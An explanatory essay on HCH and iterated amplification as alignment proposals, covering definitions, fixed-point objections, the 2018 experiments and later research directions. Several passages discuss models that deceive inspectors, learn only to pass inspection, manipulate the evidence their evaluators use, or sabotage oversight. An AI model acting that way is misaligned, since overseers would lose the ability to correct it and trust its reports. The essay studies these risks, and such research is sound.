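# Humans Consulting HCH and iterated amplification as alignment proposals

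## What HCH is and the problem it was meant to solve

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want. In it, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in January 2016 as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgement, roughly the answer they would give if they could think the matter through properly. Nobody can build HCH, but developers can try to train an AI system to give similar answers, and iterated amplification, also Christiano's idea, is a method for doing that. The main rival is value learning, in which a system models what people value from data about them and acts on that model. John Wentworth compared the two in a 2020 essay and judged HCH the worse approach.

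### Tasks too hard to check

Training a model requires a training signal, an example or score that determines which outputs the learning algorithm makes more likely. People can supply this signal through imitation, where they do the task and the model learns to produce what they did, or through rating, where they score the model's behavior and it learns to do what scores well. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) describes rating as a person watching an action and then scoring it from 1 to 5. Christiano corrected a draft of this guide to his views and then endorsed it as a reasonable account.

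Both sources fail on hard tasks. People cannot demonstrate a proof they cannot find, so a model trained by imitation is limited to roughly the level of its demonstrators. Ratings work on harder tasks, because judging is often easier than doing, but a person who would need a year to find the flaw in a plan for a power grid will rate the flawed plan highly today. The problem persisted long after Christiano's post. *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, discusses how to get AI to perform tasks so hard that people cannot tell whether it succeeded.

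A rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises hard for it. In Zhu's example, an operator wants YouTube to earn more revenue. One group of helpers turns this into the subgoal of getting more views. Another group, competent but unaware of the purpose, raises the view count by counting every view three times.

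Alignment researchers usually divide the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that people would be content to see the training objective fully achieved. Inner alignment means that the trained model pursues that objective, rather than another goal that earned the same scores during training. HCH is mainly a proposal for outer alignment. If one person cannot judge a hard answer, a great many copies of that person might be able to by sharing the work, and a model could then be trained on their verdict.

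### The definition

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018), a repost of a 2016 text, describes a human, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine returns exactly the answer Hugh would give if he could consult this same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name Christiano credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

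Christiano called HCH the best way he then had to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

As the commenter Rafael Harth pointed out under Christiano's post, the definition doesn't specify which human to use or how long each copy gets to think. HCH is therefore a family of schemes, one for each combination of human and thinking time. (Harth also noted that time has to stand still for each person while the copies below them work.) Both choices matter. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier post that survives on the wiki Arbital, Christiano conceded that a four-year-old with such a machine would say nothing more sensible about political economy than the same child without it, and that an adult with only a few seconds per question would also do badly. He offered the intuition that there was a good chance an adult with a few days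 is past some threshold, because an adult knows to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and has time to digest the reply.

### A tree with numbers in it

Drawn out, HCH is a tree, with the original question at the top and subquestions below. A finite tree is easier to picture than an endless one. Give every copy of Hugh ten minutes and ten subquestions, and let the tree run five levels below the top. The number of people is

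$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 100{,}000 = 111{,}111.$$

At ten minutes each, they put in about 18,500 hours of thought, or some nine years of full-time work for one person. If the copies work in parallel and everyone sends out all ten subquestions at once, the whole process takes an hour, because the longest chain is six people. Nine in ten are on the bottom level and have nobody to consult.

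Suppose the question at the top is whether a town should approve a small dam on its salmon river. The figures that follow are invented. Every copy of Hugh has the same river surveys and engineering reports, because a tree of this kind adds thinking but no new observations. Christiano illustrates the same limit with the exact weight of Mars, which someone without the data can't work out by reflection alone.

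The top Hugh spends a few minutes deciding what he would need to know and writes ten subquestions. Some are about floods and the price of electricity. One is, "If a six-metre dam with a standard fish ladder stood at the mill, how many adult salmon would reach the upper river each year?"

The Hugh who receives this on the first level down sees only that sentence. He does not know that a town is waiting for a decision, though he might guess. He writes ten subquestions, including "How many adult salmon pass the mill each year, going by the surveys?" and "What share of salmon get up a standard six-metre ladder?"

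On the second level, the Hugh with the counting question asks ten more copies for one year's count each. He drops one count because the counter was broken that summer, averages the rest and returns "about 8,000". Another second-level Hugh, working on the ladder question, returns "about 70%, from studies on other rivers". The first-level Hugh multiplies the two figures and returns "about 5,600, but the ladder figure comes from other rivers". The top Hugh compares this with the answer to another of his subquestions, that the upper river needs about 6,000 spawning adults to keep the population steady. He advises the town to refuse the dam unless the builders can offer a better ladder.

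Each person in the story did only what an ordinary person could do in ten minutes. The example is favorable because counting and multiplying can be split into parts with little loss. The hypothesis that hard thinking in general can be split this way is called factored cognition, and much depends on it. A commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano what a tree could do with ten queries per person, ten levels and a day of thought each, or about 1.1 billion days of work in total. Christiano guessed that it could achieve something roughly like going "from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the people could pass each other references to data, and said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

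Another reader, Richard Kennaway, doubted that anything is gained. If Hugh only hands the machine smaller questions, and the machine only imitates Hugh, then Hugh would have reached the same result alone, but later. This seems right, but Hugh would need nine years at a desk with good notes to get there alone, which is too long for an overseer who has to judge a model's plan this afternoon.

### Weak and strong HCH

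The 8,000 salmon may include hatchery fish, which do not breed in the upper river. The second-level Hugh had no way of knowing that this mattered. The Hugh above him might want to check, but under the original definition he cannot go back to the same copy. He can only put a new question to the machine, and a fresh copy who has never seen the surveys or the earlier exchange will answer it.

Writers now call this original version weak HCH. In strong HCH, which Christiano described in a later post of that name, a copy remains available after answering, and the person who asked can continue the conversation. Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on splitting up thinking tasks, explains how this works in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The method uses pointers, which are short labels that stand for a piece of data or for another person. A list of a million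 numbers will not fit into a question that somebody can read in fifteen minutes, but a pointer to the list will, and the reader can open all or part of the list or pass the pointer on unopened. When Hugh sends a message to a copy, he gets back an answer and a pointer to that copy in its current state, with the exchange in its memory. He can send any number of follow-up messages to that pointer or give it to somebody else.

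Zhu describes strong HCH a little differently, as a version in which the people can talk directly to one another and can read and write a shared memory. Ought's scheme deliberately has no memory that anyone can overwrite from a distance. Hugh's job in that scheme is to return whatever most helps the person who asked him, and that job is hard to define if his work can change a distant branch without going through that person. Zhu suggests that copies of somebody who knows no calculus could still design a rocket because the mathematics would accumulate in the shared memory, with the individual people acting like ants in a colony. Zhu is unsure how the details would work.

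According to Zhu, most people who wrote "HCH" in 2018 meant the weak version, while Christiano by then meant the strong one, so two people in the same thread could easily be arguing about different versions.

### Versions somebody could build

No machine imitates a person perfectly, so Christiano defined three variants with something real in the machine's place:

- HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P. The machine's answer is P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
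- max-HCHᴬ, for a reinforcement learning algorithm A, that is, one that learns by trial and reward. The answer is whatever A produces when it aims for the best evaluation from a human who has max-HCHᴬ to consult while evaluating.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, for a prediction market. The answer is the market's forecast of what the human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is totally different from "P's prediction of HCH", though the two are easy to confuse. For HCHᴾ, P only has to predict how one real person, Hugh, would answer a question with the present version of P as his helper. Anybody can check this prediction by giving Hugh the question, letting him put his subquestions to P, and recording his answer, which then serves as a training example. To get P's prediction of HCH, one would instead describe the endless tree to P and ask what comes out at the top. A superb predictor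 might do this very well, but nobody has ever seen the tree's output, so nobody could tell P when it was wrong.

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier wording of the same post, applies this point to reinforcement learning. It seemed to Christiano that an agent maximising the score assigned by HCH itself would be much more likely to act well than max-HCHᴬ. Ordinary training methods cannot produce such an agent because no one can supply HCH's scores. The variants that can be built have a worse target, but one for which feedback is available.

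The feedback need not take much of Hugh's time. In the earlier post on considered judgement, Christiano has the person answer about one question in a hundred while the predictor handles the rest. His first attempt used random strings as practice questions. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so a predictor can be right on 99.999% of them and still wrong on every question that makes sense. He fixed this by having the predictor generate practice questions that resemble the ones people and the machine really pose. Iterated amplification, which trains a model in rounds on the answers of a person working with copies of that model, grew out of the same line of thought.

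In Christiano's best case, each system would be as capable as the predictor, learner or market inside it, which is the most its construction allows, and would also be faithful to the human's enlightened judgement. He guessed that max-HCHᴬ would probably reach this limit on capability and that the other two probably would not. He was unsure about faithfulness and saw a tension between it and capability, since a more guarded Hugh, who refuses strange suggestions, makes the system more trustworthy but less capable. The tension seems greatest for max-HCHᴬ, where A searches for whatever Hugh will rate highly. The system again depends on Hugh's ratings and is again subject to Goodhart's law, although Hugh now has help with the rating.

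### The fixed-point objection

HCH is defined in terms of itself, and such definitions can have more than one solution. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it suggested that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird, and that an approximation might well settle on a weird one.

The notation in *Implementing our considered judgment* makes the objection exact. Let J be the machine, a function from questions to answers. Let Rᴶ(Q) be the answer that Hugh writes to Q after a few days with J at his disposal. Then J reflects Hugh's considered judgement when

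$$J(Q) = R^{J}(Q) \quad \text{for every question } Q,$$

so that more thinking, with J's help, leaves every answer where it was. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point in place, guarantees that some J of this kind exists, provided that answers may be partly random. It does not guarantee that there is only one.

The simplest bad case is a lazy Hugh, who forwards every question unchanged and repeats the answer he gets back. Then Rᴶ equals J for every J, so every function satisfies the equation, including one that always returns "yes". In a subtler case, Hugh tries to find out whether White wins from a chess position by asking about each position one move later. This works as long as the questions eventually end, but chess positions can repeat. In a loop of positions, each copy of Hugh can answer "White wins" because the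 next copy does, even when the correct answer is a draw.

Christiano described the alarming case, a "virus" V. Suppose V is a text that makes any Hugh who reads it reply with V. If the machine returns V to every question, then Hugh reads V and answers V, so the equation holds. cousin_it gave a similar example, a universal answer that brainwashes its reader into repeating it. Christiano thought such an extreme outcome unlikely, since Hugh can answer some questions without consulting anything, and it is unclear whether any text has this power over him.

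Milder versions worried Christiano more, partly because Hugh has a reason to use loops. After finding a decent plan, Hugh can ask the machine "What is the best plan?", the same question he is working on, and adopt the reply if it looks better than his own. If any copy has any chance of finding the best plan, the loop will settle on it, so Hugh gets a huge amount of search from one query. But he judges plans by how good they look to him when he reads them, so the loop would settle just as firmly on a plan that is merely the most persuasive. Christiano called the approach dangerous. He hoped that very detailed checking could remove errors faster than they arose, and said that if it could not, people should stick to well-founded questions, meaning chains of questions that are bound to end. In a blunter reply to cousin_it in 2018, he said that without well-foundedness, fixing the human does not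 fix HCH, and that if a bad solution exists, he would not count on a method to avoid it by magic.

A finite depth removes the ambiguity. The people on the bottom level have no machine, so their answers depend on Hugh alone. Their answers determine those on the level above, and so on to the top, so a given Hugh and depth produce one result, apart from any randomness in Hugh. The lazy Hugh's tree now returns whatever the bottom Hugh says unaided. The chess loop ends at the bottom level, where the copy has to admit that he does not know. A commenter called Vaniver suggested that Hugh pass down a note of how far he has already split the problem, and that copies be free to report that they got nowhere. Ought uses a budget of calls, and each person gives part of their remaining budget to each subquestion. HCH is the limit of this scheme as the budget grows without bound.

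Infection is still possible in a finite tree. A text like V can no longer sustain itself without someone writing it first, but if one of the 100,000 people at the bottom wrote it, every reader on the path up would pass it on.

The buildable variants also reopen the question, because HCHᴾ has no base case and P's target depends on what P itself returns. Harth's comment contains a way around this, which is to train a first predictor on Hugh alone, a second on Hugh consulting the first, a third on Hugh consulting the second, and so on, treating HCHᴾ as the limit of the sequence. After n steps the system imitates a tree of finite depth that started from an unaided human, so it has only one solution to approach as long as the predictions are accurate. Each step requires its own training run. A predictor that learns from its own live output avoids those separate runs, but the training process then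 determines which solution it settles on.

### Three ways to read HCH

People who argue about HCH often talk past one another. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* attributes this to three different ideas of what kind of thing HCH is. Shimi first rejects a fourth idea, that HCH explains a natural phenomenon the way a theory of oxidation does, because nobody has real-world examples of enlightened judgements to check it against.

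HCH can be read as an ideal of considered judgement. It makes loose intuitions more precise, for instance that a considered answer draws on many perspectives and changes only when new information arrives. The way to test this reading is to look for cases where HCH gives an answer that nobody would call considered. In Shimi's example, adapted from an argument by Joe Collman, Hugh is altruistic and cares above all about consequences. Asked something trivial, he may reason that the world would gain more from a cure for some cancer, and answer the question of how to cure it instead. His altruism and concern for consequences, which one would want in him, then stop HCH from answering what it was asked. The dispute over whether a tree of well-meaning people gives well-meaning answers concerns this reading. So does much of the comparison with value learning, since both approaches need some account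 of what people would want on reflection.

HCH can also be read as an intermediate alignment scheme. Shimi contrasts it with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that identifies a person's true wishes with those they would hold if they were fully informed, had unlimited time to consider every option, and understood their own minds well enough to spot their biases. That proposal defines a target but doesn't explain how to build a system that reaches it. HCH has a structure that developers can try to approximate, though it is less concrete than iterated amplification or debate, the scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. People who read HCH this way assume that its answers are desirable and ask how closely a real program could match them and what resources that would take. Disputes about this reading include whether hard problems can be divided into small pieces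 and whether training produces the HCH tree or something else. Ought's experiments also fall under this reading, including one in which people evaluated claims about movie reviews while seeing only a single step of the argument. Shimi warns against judging such work by what it reveals about whether HCH is aligned, because the work starts from the assumption that it is.

Finally, HCH can be treated as a model of computation, like a Turing machine. Theorists replace Hugh with a simple program, or with an oracle that has stated properties, and work out which problems the tree can solve. According to *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, for example, weak HCH can solve every problem solvable in exponential time, and strong HCH can solve every problem a computer can decide. Arguments about whether the recursion can catch its own wrong answers rely heavily on such results, which are exact because they leave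 out the human. Christiano stated his requirements for Hugh informally, in words like "cooperative", "intelligent" and "reasonable", and Shimi suspects that formalising them would be about as hard as formalising human values.

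## The case for amplification

Harth's way around the fixed-point problem needed a separate training run for each level of the tree. Iterated amplification does roughly the same thing with a single model that keeps training. Its supporters start from the claim that a person helped by several copies of a model can usually answer somewhat harder questions than the model can alone. If the model then learns to give the group's answers, the next group will do better still. Enough rounds might produce a system that can handle questions far beyond any one person, even though every standard it learned came from a person's judgement.

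### The training loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a working algorithm at the AI company OpenAI. A person H wants to train a model X. H and several copies of X work on a problem together, as a group written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, and X learns from this group just as an ordinary model would learn from H. Getting the group's answer is called amplification, and training X to give the same answer by itself is called distillation.

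The 2018 version deals only in questions and answers. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁, and a copy of X replies with A₁. H reads the reply, writes the next subquestion, and after k of these writes the final answer A. The transcript of the exchange is

$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A).$$

In the dam example, Hugh sent out his ten subquestions at once. Here H can choose each one in light of the replies so far. Four processes run side by side:

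1. H answers sampled questions with help from X, and the system stores every transcript.
2. A second model, H′, trains on the transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning the subquestions and the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more sampled questions. The system records each question with its answer.
4. X trains on those pairs by supervised learning, so that it predicts the group's answer directly from the question.

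The human predictor H′ saves H's time. It only has to learn how H breaks up questions and combines the answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve the whole task. But H′ must keep learning from new transcripts as X improves, because H behaves differently when an assistant returns gibberish than when it returns a sensible partial answer.

At the start X answers at random, so H has to ignore it, and X learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then put simple subquestions to X and get useful replies. With this help the group can answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. Christiano and colleagues write that at each point the group is "modestly smarter" than X alone, and X "chases this moving target".

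The target is H helped by copies of X, so it improves whenever X does. This continues until H and a group of copies can do no better than one copy alone. At that point X satisfies Christiano's fixed-point equation, $J(Q) = R^J(Q)$.

Nobody runs the tree during training, because each training example takes only H′ and a handful of calls to X. Even the small tree in the dam example needed 111,111 people. X also doesn't have to keep the tree's structure, and may solve the problem in a completely different way from H. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, because solving a problem in independent pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But this freedom also means the finished model could differ from the tree in ways nobody intended.

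### AlphaZero without the scoreboard

This loop most closely resembles the method behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves without looking ahead. A search procedure uses the network to look several moves ahead and finds better moves than the network does alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger. Researchers call the general scheme expert iteration. The search corresponds to amplification, and the network's training corresponds to distillation. Christiano took the success of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program of the same kind, as evidence that a long series of players, each imitating a slightly better one, can improve a great deal.

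Unlike Go, which has rules that determine the winner, amplification has no external objective. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H divides a question and weighs the replies, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts. The method is meant for tasks where nobody can write down a scoring rule, such as designing a good public transit system.

The lack of a final score also removes a safeguard. If AlphaZero's search has a blind spot, the program will tend to lose the games that expose it, and those losses push the network to change. If H has a blind spot about hatchery fish, H′ learns it and X learns it from H′, with no score to reveal it. Corrections have to come from H or from facts that H can look up.

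### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small algorithmic problems. In each one, X received a body of data and had to answer questions about it:

- Given a rule that shuffles the numbers from 1 to 64, where does a number land after k shuffles?
- Given 64 variables, many of them defined in terms of earlier ones, what is the value of one of them?
- Given a table of values for strings of six bits, what do the values add up to over all strings that match a pattern?
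- Given a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, how far is it from one point to another?
- Given 64 points that form several separate trees, each with one labelled point, which label belongs to the tree that contains a particular point?

No person took part. A hand-coded program played H, with a fixed way of splitting up each kind of question, and it saw only the small parts of the data that it asked for. If σ is the shuffle, the program used the rules

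$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))),$$

so a question about 2k shuffles became two questions about k shuffles. A question about a single shuffle went straight to the data and always got the correct answer.

Training proceeds in stages. Two or three shuffles need only look-ups, so the group gets these right without help from X. Once X has learned them, the group can manage four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and eventually up to 63. Written out in full, the rule for 63 shuffles takes 63 look-ups, but the trained X gives the answer directly, without consulting copies. X was always a little less accurate than the group it imitated. At each stage, the group was also a little less accurate than X had been at the stage below, because it needed several correct replies at once.

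The rule for distances is the most interesting of the five because it contains a loop. To find the first step from one point to another, the program asks X that same question. It gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever is nearer to the destination by X's estimate. Hugh's query about the best plan was the same kind of loop. The loop worked here, presumably because the program could look up whether a candidate was a real neighbour and because every distance estimate was ultimately based on links in the data. Hugh has no comparable way to check whether a plan is good or only persuasive.

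For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by supervised learning on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It took about twice as much computation per question, because the group had to produce each answer before X could train on it. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 decompositions (for the variables) and 24,000 (for the distances).

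The gap in data is large, but these tasks favour the method because each splitting rule fits into a few lines of code. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more, perhaps with a high-quality language model as H′. They still expected learning to split a task to be easier than learning to do it.

The researchers also acknowledged the limits of their experiments. Because a program stood in for H, the experiments did not test whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do so. Every task had answers that a computer could check, unlike the tasks amplification is intended for. X learned by supervised learning, although the researchers suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward instead. The practice questions already covered every subquestion that H might ask. A real designer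 would have to build such a set, a problem Christiano had already run into when he tried random strings as practice questions. The experiments did show that a model can learn stably and efficiently from a target that keeps changing and has no external score.

### Imitation, approval and reward

The group can train X in several ways, and the choice affects what the method can guarantee. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats them as separate proposals. The 2018 scheme is a form of what Hubinger calls imitative amplification. If someone asks the group how many salmon would get past the dam, the group works out the answer "about 5,600, but the ladder figure comes from other rivers" and trains X to write the same answer.

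In approval-based amplification, X writes an answer, H scores it with help from copies of X, and X is trained to get high scores. This is close to the max-HCHᴬ variant that Christiano had already defined.

Recursive reward modelling, which DeepMind researchers proposed in 2018, uses feedback on whole stretches of behaviour. The group gives feedback on what X did, a separate reward model learns to predict that feedback, and X learns to maximise the predicted reward. The feedback can reflect results, so X might operate the fish ladder's gates for a season and get a score based on how the season went.

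With a perfect predictor and unlimited data, imitation leads to HCH, a tree made up entirely of people. Approval leads to a tree in which people and models alternate. Each model gives the answer a person would most approve of, and that person judges with help from another such model. Recursive reward modelling leads to a similar mixed tree, with reward modelling in place of approval. Hubinger points out that approval can lead back to HCH if the score measures only how close the model's answer comes to what the person would have done before seeing it, since the model is then effectively imitating the person.

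Approval and reward modelling also differ in when a person judges the AI's behaviour. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, Christiano gave the example of an AI that writes his emails. He could judge an email before it is sent, after his friend replies, or three years later, when he can see how the AI's decisions affected the friendship. Later judgements are easier because the consequences are visible, but they also give the AI more room to manipulate the evidence the person relies on.

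### Hubinger's four tests

Hubinger assesses every proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do. Both matter for safety because developers will build something else if a safe method takes too many resources or produces too weak a system. Building nothing would also be safe, as Hubinger notes, but it would not reduce the risk from AI that others build.

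The strongest argument for imitative amplification is that it may be outer aligned. In the limit, it is a tree made up only of people, whom the designers can choose and instruct, so the hope is that all of the optimisation comes from humans. Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling lack this advantage because their trees also contain many models that search for high-scoring outputs, and Hubinger finds it hard to say what such a tree would do.

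None of the three training signals secures inner alignment, so Hubinger adds a separate check to each. In one version, H and copies of X inspect the current X for deception every time the training target changes, using tools that show part of the model's internal workings. In another, X is trained throughout to lower the group's estimate of the chance that it will do something catastrophic. This might prevent deception, but it could also produce a model that has only learned to pass inspection.

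Deception is hard to detect directly, so the inspectors might check for myopia instead. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, without considering the output's consequences. Imitation and approval both suit this check because they judge one answer at a time. Reward modelling over long stretches may rule out myopia, at least for single steps. But approval rewards X for fooling H, who is also the inspector.

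The ranking may well be reversed for training efficiency. People can often judge an answer that they couldn't have produced, so approval and reward modelling might teach a model more per hour of H's time than imitation would. Hubinger thinks imitating human language would probably be efficient enough for intellectual work like general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. Reward modelling can also help a model learn which of its many actions led to a good result, which approval of single answers might not teach.

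Imitation can perform no better than HCH. If some hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce, even a perfect copy of the tree will fail on them. Models trained for approval can offer ideas that no human would have had, including bad ones that sound convincing. Reward modelling also allows models to use long-term strategies. But if the models in its tree have different preferences about the final output, they could compete for control of it, which would harm both safety and performance.

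Each move away from imitation uses machine search to gain capability, but weakens the assurance that only people shaped the result. The safety arguments for amplification apply in full only to the imitative form, while the methods developers find most practical tend to rely on approval or reward.

### Why it might stay safe

Amplification doesn't require anybody to specify human values. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. Copies of X estimate construction costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for groups whom each design would serve badly. H then decides how to weigh a cheaper line against a more reliable one, and which risks are acceptable. X learns these value judgements as it learns to forecast. The authors contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which needs an accurate model of human thinking to infer goals from behaviour.

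Each round also needs only a small improvement. If ten agents together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so the method isn't limited to tasks that can be done in parallel. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, and copies of X trained only to answer the question in front of them should have less of both. This analogy makes some gain in each round plausible, but the gains could still stop well before X can solve the hardest problems.

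The most important safety argument for amplification is that each step is small. In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a persistent critic of the approach, Christiano argued that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199 and use it to oversee the next. Alignment would then work like a proof by induction. The first system, which is weak, would be aligned, and each step would preserve alignment, so the last system would be aligned too. Developers would never have to put good aims into a powerful system that lacks them.

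Yudkowsky objected to the first step, arguing that a learner that can predict complicated human judgements is already powerful enough to contain dangerous goals of its own, so the induction never begins. Christiano answered that the first step needs only a system weaker than a person and similar to those that already existed. Christiano seems to have had the stronger argument on this point, since language models now predict human judgements well and work as helpers every day.

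In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. His view roughly grants the first step of the induction but not the later steps, which also have to be nearly perfect. If each round had a 1% chance of losing something important that no later round could restore, fifty rounds would all go well only about 60% of the time.

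Supporters reply that the overseer checks X and has an advantage over it. The overseer is H with several copies of X and more time, so it should notice most of what one copy could get wrong or try to hide. Hubinger says that in the version with regular inspections, the overseer is always at least as strong as any target X has been trained to imitate. X could still become stronger than those targets if it finds a more compact way to do what they do. It will probably have to find one, because training would otherwise take too many resources. Even a stronger overseer can miss a deception if hiding one turns out to be easier than finding it.

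### Where the programme stands

In 2021 Christiano told Filan that he was still very interested in a "gradual inductive process" in which AI systems help people answer harder and harder questions and the answers become training data. But by then his own work, at a nonprofit he had founded called the Alignment Research Center, was on separating a model's knowledge from its aims. He wanted training to yield the useful knowledge without any unwanted intention. He focused most on the case of a model that represents the world in terms unlike ours, for instance as atoms where people see cats and dogs. The problem matters for amplification because H can use only what the helpers put in terms that H understands.

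Amplification trains a model to copy the group's answers and then largely relies on it to keep giving such answers. By contrast, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Alignment Research Center, in its later research, tries never to trust the input-output behaviour of a model, or even of its components. The center wants to take the model apart into pieces "that can't conspire against you". The article adds that inspecting one neuron at a time would not achieve this, because deception lies in how the components interact.

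In 2023 Christiano wrote that neither amplification nor debate was likely to scale up indefinitely without major conceptual progress. He also thought that splitting up tasks had become a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the leading labs. His original case for splitting up tasks depended on HCH giving good answers. The case for recursive reward modelling, as he understood it, depended instead on whether teams of weaker AI systems could catch a stronger one misbehaving, so a developer can use that argument without any opinion on HCH.

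Ought, whose board included Christiano in 2021, moved from experiments with people to software. It built Elicit, an AI research assistant, and spun it off as a separate company in 2023. Christiano went into government and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, worked on evaluating advanced models at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor. He joined the foundation's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason to fear a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

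In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that the AI systems themselves will find the solution.

Christiano's broader assumption has done better than HCH. In 2016 he urged researchers to work out how to align systems built with familiar machine learning methods, in case advanced AI arrived without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, calls this more or less the standard way of thinking, even if people have forgotten the original arguments.

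Amplification is now part of a larger field called scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. One of its leading advocates is Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the debate method with Christiano and Amodei and is now chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. In a public debate in August 2026 (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

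A recent experiment shows how hard it can be to get a useful group in practice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites iterated amplification as a forerunner and tests a method that divides subtasks between a person and a model. Google's Gemini split up each problem, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to paid raters. Across 3,957 questions about unsafe plans, deceptive behaviour and the like, majority answers from three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with Gemini's help. Gemini alone scored about 63.4%, based on the study's other figures, so the group beat the model by roughly one percentage point.

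The group needed the raters for the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, but help also made them worse at those. They were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with it. In one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its work.

This is an imperfect test of amplification, because the model did the splitting, whereas Christiano would have had the person do it. The standalone Gemini could also search the web on two of the eight sets of questions, while the version that helped the raters could not, and Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of the help. Still, amplification needs H to supply something X lacks, and if working with X leads H to make X's mistakes, the group has little left to teach X.

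The argument from small steps is now also used in plans to have AI systems do alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute by a team that includes Irving, describes a plan in which each generation of AI researchers works with people to gather evidence that the next generation is safe. The paper argues that this plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it.

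Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a task helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they argue that iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all lack a satisfactory way to combine answers whose errors are linked. Hugh's nine good years of salmon counts look like strong evidence, but if the counter mistook hatchery fish for wild ones every year, nine counts are barely better than one. Ten papers that all report a new model to be safe could likewise share a mistaken assumption about how models work. The overall verdict can therefore be badly overconfident even when each answer it is based on states its own uncertainty correctly.

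## The case for learning human values from data

A model trained by amplification picks up H's blind spots along with H's standards. Value learning tries to infer the wants behind H's answers, so it could serve H well even where H would choose badly. For example, the keeper of a fish ladder might open its gates at eight each morning, when he gets to the mill, although most of the salmon arrive at dawn. A system that imitates him opens the gates at eight, but one that has worked out that he wants the salmon upstream can open them at dawn. A system that learns values also doesn't need to split its thinking into ten-minute pieces.

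Researchers have tried to learn human values from data in three ways. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from what they do. Reward modelling fits a scoring function to people's ratings. Wentworth's approach, from a 2020 essay, starts with a model that has learned to predict the world, then uses labelled examples to point it at a concept of human values it already has.

### Goals from behaviour

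Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward to pursue. They noted that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a list of what to do in every situation. For example, "get the salmon upstream, but keep the mill turning" covers floods and droughts that nobody has seen the keeper handle. The review describes a similar use in self-driving cars, where engineers infer penalties from the behaviour of expert drivers and use them to guide the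 car in conditions it has not met before.

People don't always do what serves their goals, so the learner needs a model of how goals turn into actions. The usual one treats a person as rational with some random noise:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\eta\, Q_R(s,a)}.$$

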